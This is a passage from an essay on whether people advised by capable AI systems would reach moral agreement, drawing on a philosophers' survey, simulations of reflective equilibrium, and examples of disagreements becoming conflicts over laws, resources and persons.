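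Dickens could fairly reply that the survey does not test his forecast, because philosophers have not settled the facts that he thinks matter most. Among respondents, 52% favoured physicalism, the view that everything mental is physical, and 32% rejected it. Asked what makes someone the same person over time, 44% favoured a psychological account, 19% favoured a biological one, and 15% thought that identity is a further fact beyond both. Eighty-nine per cent thought that cats are conscious, 65% that fish are, and 35% that flies are. The survey does undermine a claim in the discussion of *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* that philosophers now overwhelmingly reject dualism, the view that the mind is not physical. About a fifth still accept or lean towards it as an account of consciousness.

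Views about animal consciousness don't fully explain the disagreement over eating meat, though. Almost nine in ten philosophers think cats are conscious, and presumably most would say the same of pigs and cows, but nearly half think eating meat is acceptable. They may disagree about how much farm animals suffer, the sort of comparison Dickens hopes researchers will make. They may also disagree about how much that suffering should count against a human interest, which is on his list of unsettled claims.

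The survey does not show what philosophers would think after much longer reflection or with better help. Philosophy may also encourage disagreement, since philosophers more often become known for defending unpopular views than for endorsing popular ones. An adviser without that incentive might bring out more agreement than philosophers do.

### Simulating reflection

Many philosophers describe moral reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together. Suppose someone judges it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five people, but permissible to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. She then considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It explains her first judgement but contradicts the second. She can give up the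 second judgement, or keep it and look for a subtler principle. Judith Jarvis Thomson spent years defending the view that a bystander may divert the trolley, but in 2008 she concluded that he may not. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, most philosophers still thought he should.

Researchers have built computer models of this process to test whether different starting points lead to one view. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) modelled an imaginary thinker with a set of commitments and a theory to organise them. The program adjusts each in turn. It rewards a theory that accounts for the commitments and is simple for what it covers, and it penalises commitments that stray too far from the thinker's original ones. Beisbart and colleagues found that these adjustments can improve a thinker's commitments, as supporters of the method claim.

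Later simulations with the model paired thinkers who had the same possible claims and valid arguments but random starting commitments, which in effect tests whether people who share the facts and reason perfectly will agree. Among the 2,444 pairs in which each thinker reached exactly one fully satisfactory equilibrium, 648 (about 27%) ended with the same view. The process increased agreement overall, though it seldom led both thinkers to the same view. Real people's starting views are not random, which should help them agree, but real moral questions involve far more claims than these small models do, and each extra claim is another chance to differ.

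Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled thinkers who consider one case at a time, as people do in ordinary life. When a principle conflicts with an intuition, a thinker can ignore the intuition, put the case aside, change the principle, or apply it less strictly. Two people who start with the same principles and intuitions may respond differently to the first conflict and end up with different views, even though both used reflective equilibrium correctly.

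The simulated thinkers tended to diverge when each reasoned alone. They diverged less when they shared intuitions, starting principles and ways of handling conflicts, but some divergence could remain even when they had a great deal in common. Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that when real communities reach a shared view, it is probably because their members influence one another.

The simulations give little reason to expect that people who each reflected alone with a private adviser would reach the same moral views. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky wanted his machine to predict what people would want if they had "grown up farther together". People who reflect together may agree more, but some of their agreement will come from conformity, which Moorhouse and MacAskill do not count as evidence of shared values.

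Neither model's rules include a moral truth for thinkers to discover. If such a truth existed and people's intuitions were a rough guide to it, more reflection might correct their errors and bring their views closer together. The models show that consistency and shared facts do not guarantee agreement, but the two forecasts differ on whether something else would lead people to agree.

### Sincere people who still disagree

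People can sincerely want to be good in two different ways. Emma, for example, thinks she ought to give her holiday money to charity. She may care about people in need and want to help them, whatever anyone tells her about morality. Or she may want above all to do what is right, and believe for now that this means giving. If an adviser persuaded her that she had no such duty, she would have a reason to change her plans only if she had the second motive. Dickens's forecast is most plausible if most people have that motive, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that few do.

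They give the example of a person buying her partner a birthday present. She may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection she would no longer think her partner's interests more important than a stranger's. She will probably buy the present anyway, and few people would call her insincere. Many people would regard their perfectly reflective selves as alien, or would accept advice only within limits, just as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Even a willing listener may be unable to follow the argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare explaining it to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

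Suppose Ruth and Martin are both willing to follow their advisers wherever reflection leads. Each adviser could simulate a thousand careful versions of the person it advises, with slightly different starting points and ways of reflecting. Ruth's adviser reports that 600 of her versions oppose the law on euthanasia, and Martin's reports that 300 of his do. Both reports could be accurate. If so, Ruth and Martin would still disagree, and they would know that neither ignorance nor carelessness was the reason. They would also know that each might easily have come to the other's view, which could make them more willing to compromise.

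It would be harder to live with a result in which all thousand versions of Ruth opposed the law and all thousand versions of Martin supported it. The advisers would have given both Ruth and Martin excellent grounds for confidence. Their sincerity would not help, because it would give each a reason to hold firm.

### When disagreement becomes conflict

People can disagree about morality all their lives without getting in each other's way. If Emma gives away her share of the holiday money and Fred spends his on a trip, they have a moral disagreement but little conflict. People come into conflict when their moral views lead them to make competing claims on the same thing, usually a law, a resource or a person.

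Ruth and Martin make rival claims on a law, because their country cannot both allow and forbid doctors to end a patient's life. It can let doctors who object refuse to take part, but that would not satisfy Ruth, who objects on behalf of the patients. Two surgeons with one donated kidney have rival claims on a resource if one wants to give it to the youngest patient and the other to the patient who has waited longest. A second kidney would end their conflict, though they would still disagree about which patient should have priority. Two daughters may have rival claims on a person if they disagree about whether to treat their mother's pneumonia, and no extra resource would let both have their way.

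People often disagree about whether a rival claim exists. A man who eats meat may say that his dinner is his own business and that vegetarians can eat what they like. A vegetarian who thinks the animal has a right to live will reply that he has left out the animal. Similarly, one side of the abortion dispute sees a woman's decision about her own body, while the other sees two people with opposed interests. In such cases, telling people to live and let live assumes that one side is right.

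Having similar values does not always reduce conflict. Forethought describes two people who care most about worship but worship different gods, and a third who cares most about the environment. The worshippers seem to have more in common, but they want the same kind of thing for incompatible purposes. If a town has one hall to give away, both worshippers will want it, while the environmentalist may not mind who gets it.

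People also differ in how much it would take to satisfy them. Some would be content if humanity survived in comfort on one planet, while others want as much happiness in the universe as possible. Philosophical Multicore and Forethought both point out that a small share of the universe could satisfy the first group almost completely and leave nearly everything to the second. Bargaining, in which each side gives way on what matters less to it, can help people with different priorities live with their disagreement. It helps least when two groups each want as much as possible of different things, because they would compete for all the same resources.

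Very capable advisers could change which disagreements become conflicts without changing anyone's values. If they helped scientists grow meat without animals as cheaply as farmers raise it, meat-eaters could eat meat that vegetarians had no reason to object to. But advisers could also create conflicts over things nobody can control now. Parents cannot yet choose their children's temperaments, so those who would want obedient children and those who think that choice wrong have little to fight about, but they would disagree over what the law should allow as soon as the choice became possible.

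Sincere moral conviction can make these conflicts harder to settle than clashes of interest. Someone who opposes a new road because it will lower the value of her house may drop her objection if the builders pay her enough. But someone who opposes a law because she thinks it allows the killing of innocent people is not asking for anything for herself, and would probably be insulted by an offer of money.
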